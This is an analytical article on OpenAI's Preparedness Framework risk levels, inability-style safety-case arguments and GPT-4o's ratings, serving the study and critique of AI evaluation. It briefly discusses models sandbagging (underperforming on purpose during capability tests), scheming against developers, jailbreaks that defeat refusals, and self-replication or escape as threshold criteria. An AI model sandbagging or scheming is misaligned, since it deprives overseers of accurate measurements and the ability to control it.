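# OpenAI's Preparedness Framework Risk Ratings, Reconstructed as Arguments

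## How OpenAI's framework turns test results into risk levels

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests its most capable AI models for abilities that could help cause mass casualties or enormous economic damage. Its policy for this testing, the Preparedness Framework, lists a few dangerous areas of capability, describes in words what a model must be able to do to reach each risk level, and ties restrictions on release and further development to the upper levels. OpenAI reports the results in a system card, a document published with a model that explains how it was tested for safety. A system card can be long, but its verdict in each area is usually a word or a short phrase, such as "Medium" or "does not reach High".

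The framework has had two versions. Version 1, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dates from December 2023. OpenAI used it to rate GPT-4o (a general chat model that handles speech and images as well as text), o1 (a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before it answers) and deep research (an agent that browses the web and writes reports). Version 2, the *Preparedness Framework*, replaced it on 15 April 2025. It applied to the later reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, ChatGPT agent (which operates a computer on a user's behalf) and GPT-5. Both versions are company policy that OpenAI wrote, applies to its own models and can amend.

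### Version 1: four categories, four levels

Version 1 deals with catastrophic risk, which OpenAI defined as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or many people killed or severely harmed. A model gets a rating of Low, Medium, High or Critical in each of four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that its thresholds from Medium upwards were "speculative" and would change with further research.

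In cybersecurity, a Low model helps attackers only with non-programming tasks, such as translation, and cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack. A Medium model makes skilled operators much more productive, for example by more than halving the time they need to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Without human intervention, a High model with tools can either find and demonstrate valuable exploits against well-defended targets or carry out a whole operation of this kind from a detailed strategy. A Critical model can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in all software projects, or can devise and execute a novel attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal.

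The CBRN levels depend mostly on whom the model helps. A Low model is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gives existing experts meaningfully better help towards making a known threat, which OpenAI considered a limited risk because such people already have expertise and a reputation. A model reaches High if it enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or enables anyone with basic training (OpenAI's example is an introductory undergraduate biology course) to create a CBRN threat. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a novel agent as dangerous as the pathogens in the top class of the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC), enables anyone to make a known threat, or can run the full engineering or synthesis process through connected equipment with no human involved.

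OpenAI rated models' persuasiveness by comparing them with human persuaders. A Low model is about as persuasive as a poor-quality article, a Medium model as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a conversation with a randomly chosen person, and a High model as a "country-wide change agent". A Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that runs against their own interest.

For model autonomy, a Low model can take single actions when explicitly instructed. A Medium model can reliably carry out sequences of varied actions and acquire resources, for instance by renting a server, or it can complete well-specified coding tasks on a toy codebase with basic scaffolding (software that lets the model use tools and work in steps). A High model can do open-ended, novel machine-learning work in a production codebase that would bring it significantly closer to improving itself. A Critical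 model can survive and copy itself at a profit with little instruction, escape despite current security, or do AI research without people.

### Why the line between Medium and High carried the consequences

OpenAI may deploy a model only if its risk level is Medium or below after mitigation, meaning after OpenAI has applied safety measures such as training the model to refuse harmful requests. It may develop a model further only if the level after mitigation is High or below. OpenAI must also tighten security against theft if a model reaches High before mitigation, or if it forecasts that the model will.

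In effect, the overall rating in Version 1 is the highest of the four category ratings, though the framework has no formula for combining them. Its commitments apply when any category rises, so one High is enough to hold up a release even if the other three categories are Low.

Rating a model Low when it deserved Medium would mislead readers of the system card, but OpenAI's obligations under these rules would be the same. Rating a model Medium when it deserved High would put it on the market without the protections that the policy requires. In the CBRN category, Medium and High differ in whether the model helps a trained expert or someone with one biology course, which no score on a question set measures directly.

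Medium did have one formal role, since OpenAI could release a High model only after mitigations lowered its risk to Medium or below. No model had needed this by the time OpenAI replaced version 1. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had so far been confident in releasing its models because of their own limitations, and that even without safeguards, the most advanced ones could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity.

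### From a score to a level

OpenAI uses proxy tests, measurable tasks that stand in for dangerous ones, because it cannot responsibly let a student try to build a weapon with a model's help. Its biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions on how to troubleshoot laboratory work. A high score is evidence that the model has knowledge a weapon-maker would need, but it does not by itself show that a novice could use that knowledge.

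Refusals are a second difficulty, because a model that declines every question about pathogens will score near zero whatever it knows. OpenAI therefore also tests a helpful-only model, a variant trained not to refuse, so that the score reflects ability. Version 2 makes it a general aim that the tested version should have a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the relevant tests.

Neither version gives the score at which a level begins. Version 1 includes a sample scorecard with "X%" where the numbers would go. In one of its examples, a model stays at Low in CBRN because biologists with doctorates who use GPT and a search engine write no better instructions for developing a dangerous agent than those who use the search engine alone. Version 2 introduced indicative thresholds, which are scores on automated tests that OpenAI sets in advance. A model that reaches one may have reached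 a capability threshold. OpenAI can then check the result with slower "deep dives", such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. Crossing an indicative threshold does not settle the rating, which also depends on the "holistic judgment" of the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel that makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership.

So there is no point in either version at which arithmetic alone produces the word in the system card.

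### Version 2: what High means now

Version 2 keeps only the High and Critical levels. High covers capabilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI now counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or if the economic damage would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical covers capabilities that open a new kind of route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI tracks a category only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The three categories that met these criteria are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

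| Category | High in version 1 (2023) | High in version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field enough help to create a threat | Gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
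| Nuclear and radiological | Same wording as for biological and chemical | No threshold; OpenAI studies it as a research category |
| Cybersecurity | Finds and demonstrates high-value exploits against hardened targets without a human, or executes such operations end to end from a detailed strategy | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating them end to end against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities |
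| Model autonomy; in version 2, AI self-improvement | Executes open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase that amount to a significant step towards self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving each OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured from their 2024 baseline |
| Persuasion | Persuades as effectively as a country-wide change agent | No threshold; OpenAI handles it outside the framework |

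The 2021 comparison measures what a novice could do with the model that they could not have done with the search engines and textbooks available before ChatGPT. The fixed date prevents small improvements from escaping notice. If each new model were compared with whatever is available today, a series of models could greatly increase what novices can do without any one of them reaching the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), thought the new biological and chemical definitions made more sense than the old ones. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes on AI companies' safety policies, pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High threshold does not specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. This omission is serious because two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about the rating.

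The revision also narrowed High in one respect. In version 1, a model reached High if it could help an expert develop a novel but modest biological threat. Version 2 counts help to experts only at Critical, and only for highly dangerous agents. It also drops the Critical criterion of enabling anyone at all to make a known threat, but keeps the one for fully automating the work.

Mowshowitz judged the cybersecurity thresholds reworded but essentially unchanged, though they changed somewhat more than that. The High target went from "hardened" to "reasonably hardened", and the Critical threshold went from zero-days in all software projects to zero-days in many hardened real-world critical systems, a bar that a real model could clear. Stein-Perlman called the High threshold vague and worried about its emphasis on automation, since a model might make human attackers far more effective well before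 it replaced them.

OpenAI now defines its self-improvement threshold by a model's effect on its research staff, relative to a 2024 baseline, instead of by a task the model can do. Mowshowitz objected that with a 2021 baseline, OpenAI's models would already have been very close to the threshold in April 2025. Critical now requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. He considered the second measure useful only in hindsight because several generations of models would have gone by before anyone could confirm it. Self-replication and escape, which used to trigger Critical, no longer define a tracked threshold of their own. Autonomous replication became a research category, an area where OpenAI wants better threat models and tests before it sets formal levels. OpenAI also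 moved nuclear and radiological capabilities there, reasoning that the essential knowledge is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can study the question fully outside a classified setting.

### The new rules for release

Under version 2, OpenAI does not deploy a model rated High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A High rating in biology and chemistry requires protection against misuse and against theft of the model. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment, where the model pursues harmful ends of its own, if the model will be used at large scale inside the company. In self-improvement, it requires only security controls. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

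*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, presented this as a loosening. It reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above Medium but would now release High models with precautions. Mowshowitz, though critical of the new document, thought the practical difference was small. The text of version 1 supports his view, since it also allowed the release of a High model once mitigations had brought it down to Medium.

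Version 2 changed how OpenAI has to show that its mitigations work. Under version 1, it would repeat the capability tests on the protected model and look for a lower level. OpenAI now calls that approach "flawed", and Stein-Perlman agreed because a protected model usually refuses direct requests, but a determined user can get round the refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat the training. In version 2, the level describes what the model can do, and OpenAI must argue separately that the safeguards work. This is better reasoning, but it replaces a defined target with the phrase "sufficiently minimize", and Stein-Perlman could find nothing in the document on how much assurance would suffice.

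OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first establish that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, then announce it and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn that the clause was a sign of a coming race to the bottom.

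### The loss of Low and Medium

OpenAI said it deleted the two lower levels because they were "not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's announcement of version 2, describes the two remaining thresholds as mapping to specific commitments. This is a fair account of the rules, because no obligation ever began at Low or Medium.

But the levels also helped readers compare models. Mowshowitz had treated them as a scale from 0 to 4, placing GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, at 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion. He regretted losing both the scale and the clear chart that came with it. Version 1 defended gradations on similar grounds, arguing that watching a risk climb would help OpenAI get ahead of it. A move from Low to Medium in biology was a public warning that the next step would have consequences. Under version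 2, a model just short of High receives the same verdict as a model nowhere near it, and anyone who wants to tell them apart has to use the test results.

### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and did not keep it even as a research category. It argued that the problem needs answers from society at large, that its usage rules already prohibit political manipulation, and that persuasion risks do not fit its definition of severe harm. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that recent OpenAI models had already risen to Medium in this category. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies deprioritized risks just as their systems approached them. A Medium rating never blocked a release, so the removal did not free any model that was waiting, but it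 meant that a High rating for persuasion could no longer block one later.

Outside experts disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-manipulated media, called the downgrade a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous safety researcher told Fortune it was reasonable to address persuasion through terms of service, since the risk is amorphous and hard to test before release. Stein-Perlman also agreed with the removal, though he was still somewhat worried about manipulation and deception by models.

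Mowshowitz objected to the requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, which he suspected was the decisive criterion. He argued that a sufficiently persuasive system could talk people out of changing their minds and out of believing that anything was wrong, so harm from persuasion may be less reversible than it looks. His argument is strongest at the old High and Critical levels, which OpenAI stopped testing for. It is much weaker against the op-ed standard of Medium, where ordinary misuse policies seem a reasonable tool.

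### Developments in 2026

OpenAI has since restored some of what version 2 removed, in another form. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. It sorts capabilities into three tiers. The lowest CBRN tier runs from minimal advantage over a search engine to minor uplift for experts, roughly combining the old Low and Medium levels. The middle tier matches version 2's High. The document also brings back harmful manipulation, as an exploratory category without defined tiers.

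OpenAI has also begun to use the top level of the scale, Critical. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was under way in August 2026. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, the first at that level. OpenAI's stated reason was that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding closely follows the 2025 wording, but it would not have met the equivalent clause of version 1, which required the same ability across all software.

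## The steps of an argument that a model is below a danger threshold

When OpenAI rates a model below High, it claims that the model cannot do something dangerous, and its main evidence is that the model did poorly on tests. Researchers call this an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe in some respect because it could not do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* describes this argument as implicit whenever anyone uses capability tests to show that a system is safe.

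The literature on inability arguments grew out of work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The technique formally entered the UK's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues applied it to advanced AI and distinguished four reasons for thinking a system safe. The system may be unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), unable to do so under the restrictions around it (control), able but reliably well behaved (trustworthiness), or vouched for by credible AI advisers (deference). They compared the system to a robber near a diamond, and an inability argument to the claim that the robber is an infant, so the locks on the door don't matter.

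### The six premises

Written out in full, the argument for a below-High verdict goes like this, where T is the score at which testers would start to worry:

1. The threshold describes the dangerous capability.
2. A model with that capability would score at least T on the proxy tests.
3. The tests drew out what the model can do.
4. The tested system is the one released, or no weaker.
5. The score was below T.
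6. Nothing else in the evidence outweighs this.

Conclusion: the model is below the threshold.

Premises 2 and 5 form the core of the argument. If every capable model scores at least T and this model scored less, then it is not capable. Premise 3 rules out poor test conditions as the cause of the low score, and premise 4 extends the result to the product people will use. Without premise 1, the conclusion could be true and the model still dangerous, because the threshold could be badly drawn. Premise 6 is needed because the other premises are only probable, so contrary evidence can still overturn the conclusion.

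A score above T removes the reason for rating a model below High, but it does not prove that the model is High. Under premise 2, some harmless models may also score above T, perhaps because they have memorised the answers. OpenAI can then look for better evidence or treat the model as High as a precaution, as it did with ChatGPT agent.

This form condenses longer ones. Clymer and colleagues also require that the system keep failing after fine-tuning (further training on the test tasks themselves), and that the people who looked for dangerous uses be about as inventive as real attackers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed version for cyberattacks. One of its sample claims is that a system cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure.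 Nobody can test that directly, so the paper substitutes a claim about scores on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Each substitution depends on a further claim that the substitute represents what it replaces. Goemans and colleagues support some of these claims with experiments or expert opinion and openly leave others as assumptions without evidence, including the assumption that they have identified every important way a test can understate a system's ability.

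### What supports each premise

Only premise 5 is a test result. Testers can give some support to premises 3 and 4 by varying the test conditions or repeating the tests on the final version of the model. Premises 1, 2 and 6 instead need an analysis of how the harm would happen, measurements of what people can do, and judgment about how the evidence fits together.

A mistake in premise 1 does not show up in the scores. Google DeepMind published a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind assumed that causing such harm would require the model to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware of its own situation. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues offer two ordinary accidents as counterexamples.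 In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In 2012 a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, only access to a privileged system and a failure of ordinary controls. If these counterexamples hold, a model could fail every stealth test and still be able to cause severe harm.

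Vagueness also weakens premise 1. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) recommends starting any assessment by clearly defining the target, before considering whether the measurements support the claim. OpenAI's biological threshold does poorly by this standard because it doesn't specify what share of novices a model must help.

According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), premise 2 requires that success on the proxy test be necessary for success at the dangerous task. If a model could do the dangerous task by a route the test doesn't cover, failing the test is only weak evidence of inability. An easy test can therefore support a better inability argument than a hard one, because many capable attackers might fail a very hard test, but all of them would pass a sufficiently easy one. Barnett and Thiergart thought testers could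 perhaps justify the condition for misuse by people, whose methods experts understand, but saw no clear way to justify it for AI systems that act on their own, which may find routes no human would take.

To choose T, testers need to know how people with different levels of skill perform without the model. Goemans and colleagues consider experiments the ideal source, though volunteers may lack the motivation and practical constraints of a real attacker. They also warn that a developer under commercial pressure might choose tasks on which its model does badly. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a statistical check in which researchers measure how similar a proxy is to other tasks and show that it predicts results on the similar ones before extending the finding further. Its example of an adequate standard is an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning that the proxy accounts for more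 than a quarter of the variation in new data. This is a modest requirement, since a proxy could meet it and still leave most of the variation unexplained.

Premise 3 concerns elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability. Clymer and colleagues point out that a single success shows that a system has an ability, but it is hard to show that a system lacks one, since a better prompt might have worked. They prefer to fine-tune the system on human demonstrations of the task and see whether it still fails. Continued failure is strong evidence that the system lacks the ability, though they list several ways it can mislead. The system may be able to do the task only by a method that the demonstrations don't contain, there may be too few demonstrations, or a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. Such a system might also sandbag, which means underperforming on purpose.

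A test can also understate a model's ability if its token budget is too small. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, allowing repeated submissions and far more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) than testers usually do. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the budgets were ten to a thousand times the usual defaults. Scores on several benchmarks, including the cybersecurity ones, kept rising well past the usual budgets, and newer models generally scored higher when the budget was large. A test with a fixed budget can therefore understate each new generation by more than the last. Testers can partly avoid this by raising the budget until the score stops improving, but McFadyen and colleagues caution that scores may level off because of a time limit or a cap on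 the number of steps.

OpenAI uses helpful-only models, which removes refusals as one cause of low scores. The rest of premise 3 must still be shown separately for each model.

Premise 4 is ambiguous because "the model" can mean several things. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether DeepMind's case covered the language model alone or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it. Testers do not have to use the exact product. They can use a version with fewer refusals and more tools if it is at least as capable, because its failure on the tests is evidence that the product would fail too. The premise can also become false after release. Clymer and colleagues describe a system that at first cannot help develop a biological weapon but later learns the missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

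In OpenAI's process, the Safety Advisory Group does most of the weighing of evidence under premise 6. It has to consider contrary evidence, such as an expert getting useful help from a model that scored badly. A lot depends on this judgement because nothing else supports the verdict. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which discusses part of DeepMind's case, notes that many of the known objections would defeat an inability argument on its own. They matter less where the developer also relies on control measures and other safeguards. Under OpenAI's framework, a mistaken below-High verdict can mean that those safeguards are missing too.

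### A worked example

Goemans and colleagues treated each claim in their template as either true or false, and suggested that later work assign probabilities to the claims. The numbers below are invented to show how much the argument depends on premises 2 and 3.

Suppose that before any testing there is a 30% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. The tests miss a capable model 20% of the time, because the proxy is imperfect or the elicitation weak. An incapable model scores below T 95% of the time. Now the model scores below T. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is capable all the same:

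(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.060 / 0.725 ≈ 8%

Among 1,000 such models, 60 of the 300 capable ones would score below T, as would 665 of the 700 incapable ones. So 60 of the 725 low scores would belong to dangerous models.

If the tests miss a capable model 60% of the time, 180 capable models score below T and the figure becomes 180 out of 845, or about 21%. A system card could describe the same score in the same words in both cases, although the tests cut the risk by almost three quarters in the first case and by less than a third in the second.

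Barrett and colleagues weighed DeepMind's evidence in a similar way, by asking whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. In the invented example, a low score is 4.75 times as likely from an incapable model as from a capable one when the tests miss 20% of capable models, but only about 1.6 times as likely when they miss 60%. The reviewers did not publish point estimates for the real case because they thought the inputs were too subjective and the pieces of evidence too dependent on one another. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in actual use.

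Entangled evidence matters when a developer reports several tests. If the first example had a second test suite that also missed 20% of capable models, but for unrelated reasons, only 12 of the original 300 capable models would score low on both, and the remaining risk would fall to about 2%. If the second suite only repeated the results of the first, the risk would stay at 8%. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists this problem among the objections to DeepMind's case, whose two inability claims rest on the same proxy method.

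The risk also depends on the starting probability. If experts already think a model is 60% likely to be capable, the better of the two tests leaves a 24% risk. The AI Security Institute likewise says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, partly because nobody can be sure the threshold is in the right place. Clymer and colleagues recommend showing a margin of safety. If a model also fails much easier versions of the task, small errors in the tests or later improvements in how people use the model are less likely to matter.

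That margin shrinks as models improve. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and that later ones would have to rest mainly on other grounds. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) also predicts that the inability argument will fail for sufficiently advanced systems. In cybersecurity, the argument has already failed for OpenAI's most capable models, as the Critical designation of Astra shows.

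### When a model never succeeds

If a model fails every attempt at a task, its true success rate may still be above zero, but the number of failures limits how high it is likely to be. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this rate is about 3/n. At that confidence level, 100 failures put the rate below about 3%, and 300 put it below about 1%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30 patients.

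A rate below 3% can still be too high. A model that succeeded 3% of the time would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a hacker who can see when an attack has worked may need only one success. Showing with 99% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take far more testing, roughly 4,600 attempts with no successes.

The limit also applies only to the tasks, prompt, tools, token budget and model version that the testers used. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, and a better prompt or a larger budget changes that chance. If a software fault prevented the model from submitting its answers, the rule would put the success rate below 0.0003% after a million attempts. That limit would be correct for the faulty setup but would not measure what the model can do. A hundred attempts at one problem also give little evidence about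 how the model would perform on a hundred different problems. More attempts therefore reduce the effect of luck in premise 5, but they do not reduce any weakness in premises 2, 3 and 4.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. If they never test patients' livers, they will find no liver damage, however many patients they enrol. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long.

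## GPT-4o: three Low ratings and one borderline Medium

The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, reports that the Safety Advisory Group recommended rating the model Low in cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy, and "borderline medium" in persuasion, all before mitigations. The highest category sets the overall rating, so GPT-4o was rated Medium overall.

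The release required only that GPT-4o be below High. The Low ratings also indicated how far below High it was, but the evidence for this margin is weaker than the evidence that it was below High at all.

### What OpenAI left unstated

OpenAI covers premises 3 and 4 of the inability argument in general terms. It used various methods to bring out the model's abilities, including custom training "where relevant". However, Stein-Perlman (2024), in a post also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, saw no mention of fine-tuning in these tests. OpenAI tested the model throughout development and again just before launch, but does not say which version produced which score. For premise 6, it published the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation without the group's reasons.

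Premise 5 is incomplete because OpenAI reports scores but never gives T, the score at which the rating would have changed. For persuasion, it mentions "pre-registered thresholds", cut-offs fixed before the study, but does not publish them. OpenAI also doesn't state premise 2, the link between the threshold and the test, so the table gives the most natural version for each category.

| Category and verdict | Level the verdict rules out | Unstated premise 2 |
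|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity: Low | Medium: more than halves the time skilled operators need for key tasks | A model this useful to a person would also solve a certain share of hacking challenges alone |
| Biological threats: Low | Medium: meaningfully improves an expert's ability to create a known threat | Such a model would raise people's scores on written questions by a certain amount |
| Model autonomy: Low | Medium: chains varied actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks on a toy codebase | Such a model would complete the replication tasks from start to finish |
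| Persuasion: borderline Medium | High: persuades as effectively as a country-wide change agent | Such a model would beat professional writers overall |

### Hacking challenges

OpenAI tested GPT-4o on 172 capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional level, covering web applications, reverse engineering, remote exploitation and cryptography. The model worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and had ten attempts at each challenge, with up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It completed 19% of the high-school challenges, none of the collegiate ones and 1% of the professional ones. With only 172 challenges, that 1% is probably one or two successes.

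These scores are good evidence that GPT-4o was below High. A model that can break into well-defended systems without help should be able to solve some university-level exercises, so these exercises are the kind of easy test that makes an inability argument strong.

The inference to a Low rating is weaker because Medium concerns how much a model speeds up a skilled human, and OpenAI tested the model alone. GPT-4o often began with a reasonable strategy and corrected mistakes in its code, but failed to change strategy when the first one didn't work. A human expert working with the model could make that change. Version 1's sample scorecard included a test in which people attempt hacking challenges with and without the model, but OpenAI reports no such test for GPT-4o.

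Some failures also had more to do with the set-up than with skill, such as when the model printed files so large that they filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Stein-Perlman thought the set-up sounded good, but he thought much better prompting or scaffolding might be possible. He also wanted OpenAI to publish a sample of the challenges, as Google DeepMind had done with its own.

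### The biology study

For biology, OpenAI did test people, randomly assigning experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, GPT-4o, or a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. The questions covered the five stages from ideation to release. OpenAI wrote them and their marking schemes with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national-security work.

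This design fits the threshold well because the internet group provides the comparison that a Low rating needs. But OpenAI gives the pass rates only in a chart and doesn't state in the text how many people took part or how large an improvement would have counted as Medium.

Stein-Perlman thought GPT-4o clearly gave users a boost in this study. If that is right, the Low rating depends on another premise. The Safety Advisory Group may have judged the boost too small to count as "meaningfully improved" assistance, or it may have doubted that improved written answers would make anyone better at producing a weapon. Either view could be reasonable, but OpenAI published no argument for either.

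GPT-4o also scored 69% on questions about troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that textbooks tend to omit. The score counts the model's most common answer over ten tries. This result bears directly on the rating because Version 1 lists tacit knowledge as an example of the help that makes a model Medium. With no human score or cut-off for comparison, a reader cannot tell whether 69% is reassuring.

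The CBRN category also covers more than the tests do. In Version 1's sample scorecard, OpenAI imagines running the same comparison for chemical, nuclear and radiological threats too, but it reports results only for biology, under the heading "Biological Threats".

### A hundred failures at autonomous replication

The autonomy evaluations tested whether GPT-4o could do some of the groundwork for operating and spreading without human help. One task was to build a relay for access to OpenAI's models, a simple piece of software engineering in support of fraud. Another was to get an open-source language model running, given access to an account on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Easier versions offered hints or covered a single step.

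GPT-4o failed all 100 trials of the end-to-end tasks, which by the 3/n rule puts its true success rate below about 3%. OpenAI does not say how it divided the trials among the tasks, so this limit applies at best to the average success rate across an unknown mix of tasks.

GPT-4o also failed all ten trials on selected machine-learning engineering tasks from METR, an independent organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Ten trials are too few for the shortcut, which would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 30%; the exact formula gives 26%. A model that succeeded a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

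GPT-4o's score of 0% on the replication tests depended on human judgment. A few attempts passed OpenAI's automated grader, but human reviewers found that the model had not completed the task. In one example, it had started a web server with the right interface, but the server never got any output from a language model. OpenAI was right not to count this as a success.

GPT-4o's coding results are a better reason to question the Low rating. Under version 1, well-specified coding on a toy codebase is enough for Medium, even if a model cannot acquire resources. GPT-4o solved 63% of the questions in OpenAI's research coding interview on the first try, and 95% when it had 100 tries. It also solved 19% of the 477 problems OpenAI used from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software faults. A model that can fix that many real faults could probably complete some well-specified tasks on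 a toy codebase.

OpenAI would presumably reply that GPT-4o was not reliable enough, since it concluded that the model could not "robustly take autonomous actions". In version 1, however, "robustly" appears in the clause about chained actions and resources, not in the coding clause. The Safety Advisory Group must have assumed that occasional success at coding was not enough. This is the easiest of the three Low ratings to dispute. The case for a rating below High is much stronger, because High requires open-ended, novel research work on a production codebase.

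Two outside groups also tested the model. METR used tasks ranging from converting a data file, which takes an expert as little as five minutes, to training a sound classifier, which takes almost 16 hours. The PDF edition of the card reports that METR found no significant increase over GPT-4 in the abilities these tasks test. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, ran 14 tasks and thought it unlikely that GPT-4o could scheme catastrophically. GPT-4o reasoned well about other people's beliefs when answering questions but poorly when it had to act on that reasoning. Both groups tested GPT-4o after the text model's release, so neither could have influenced the decision to launch it. Stein-Perlman called this better than nothing but much worse than testing before release.

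### Why text persuasion reached Medium

OpenAI measured how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations moved people's opinions on political topics, including abortion, the minimum wage and immigration. It compared the AI material with articles by professional human writers. The AI material was not more persuasive than the human material overall, but it was in "three instances out of twelve". OpenAI therefore concluded that the model's text "marginally" crossed from Low into Medium.

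OpenAI does not specify what it counted as beating the human material, and the meaning of three out of twelve depends on this. If a win means only that the AI's average effect was larger, a model as persuasive as the professionals would win about six comparisons on average, and three or fewer only about 7% of the time. The result would then suggest that GPT-4o was somewhat less persuasive than the professionals. If a win had to be statistically significant at the 5% level, chance alone would produce three or more wins only about 2% of the time, which would suggest that GPT-4o really was more persuasive on some topics. Both calculations treat the comparisons as independent, which is only roughly right.

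Version 1 also supports two standards for Medium. Its definition requires only persuasiveness "comparable" to typical human writing, which a model could achieve without winning any comparisons, as long as it came close to the professionals. The sample scorecard sets a harder standard, since its Medium model changes people's beliefs significantly more than human-written controls do. By that standard, GPT-4o's overall result would be Low, and only its three wins point towards Medium.

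The rating could therefore have been Low if OpenAI had required the model to beat human writers overall. Under the definition, it would also have been Low if the text had been no more persuasive than a low-quality article. OpenAI describes no comparison with such an article, so the study could not show where that boundary lay. The pre-registered cut-offs may have determined the rating, but only OpenAI can check this. The Safety Advisory Group's "borderline medium" is not one of the framework's four levels, and the scorecard lists the rating as Medium.

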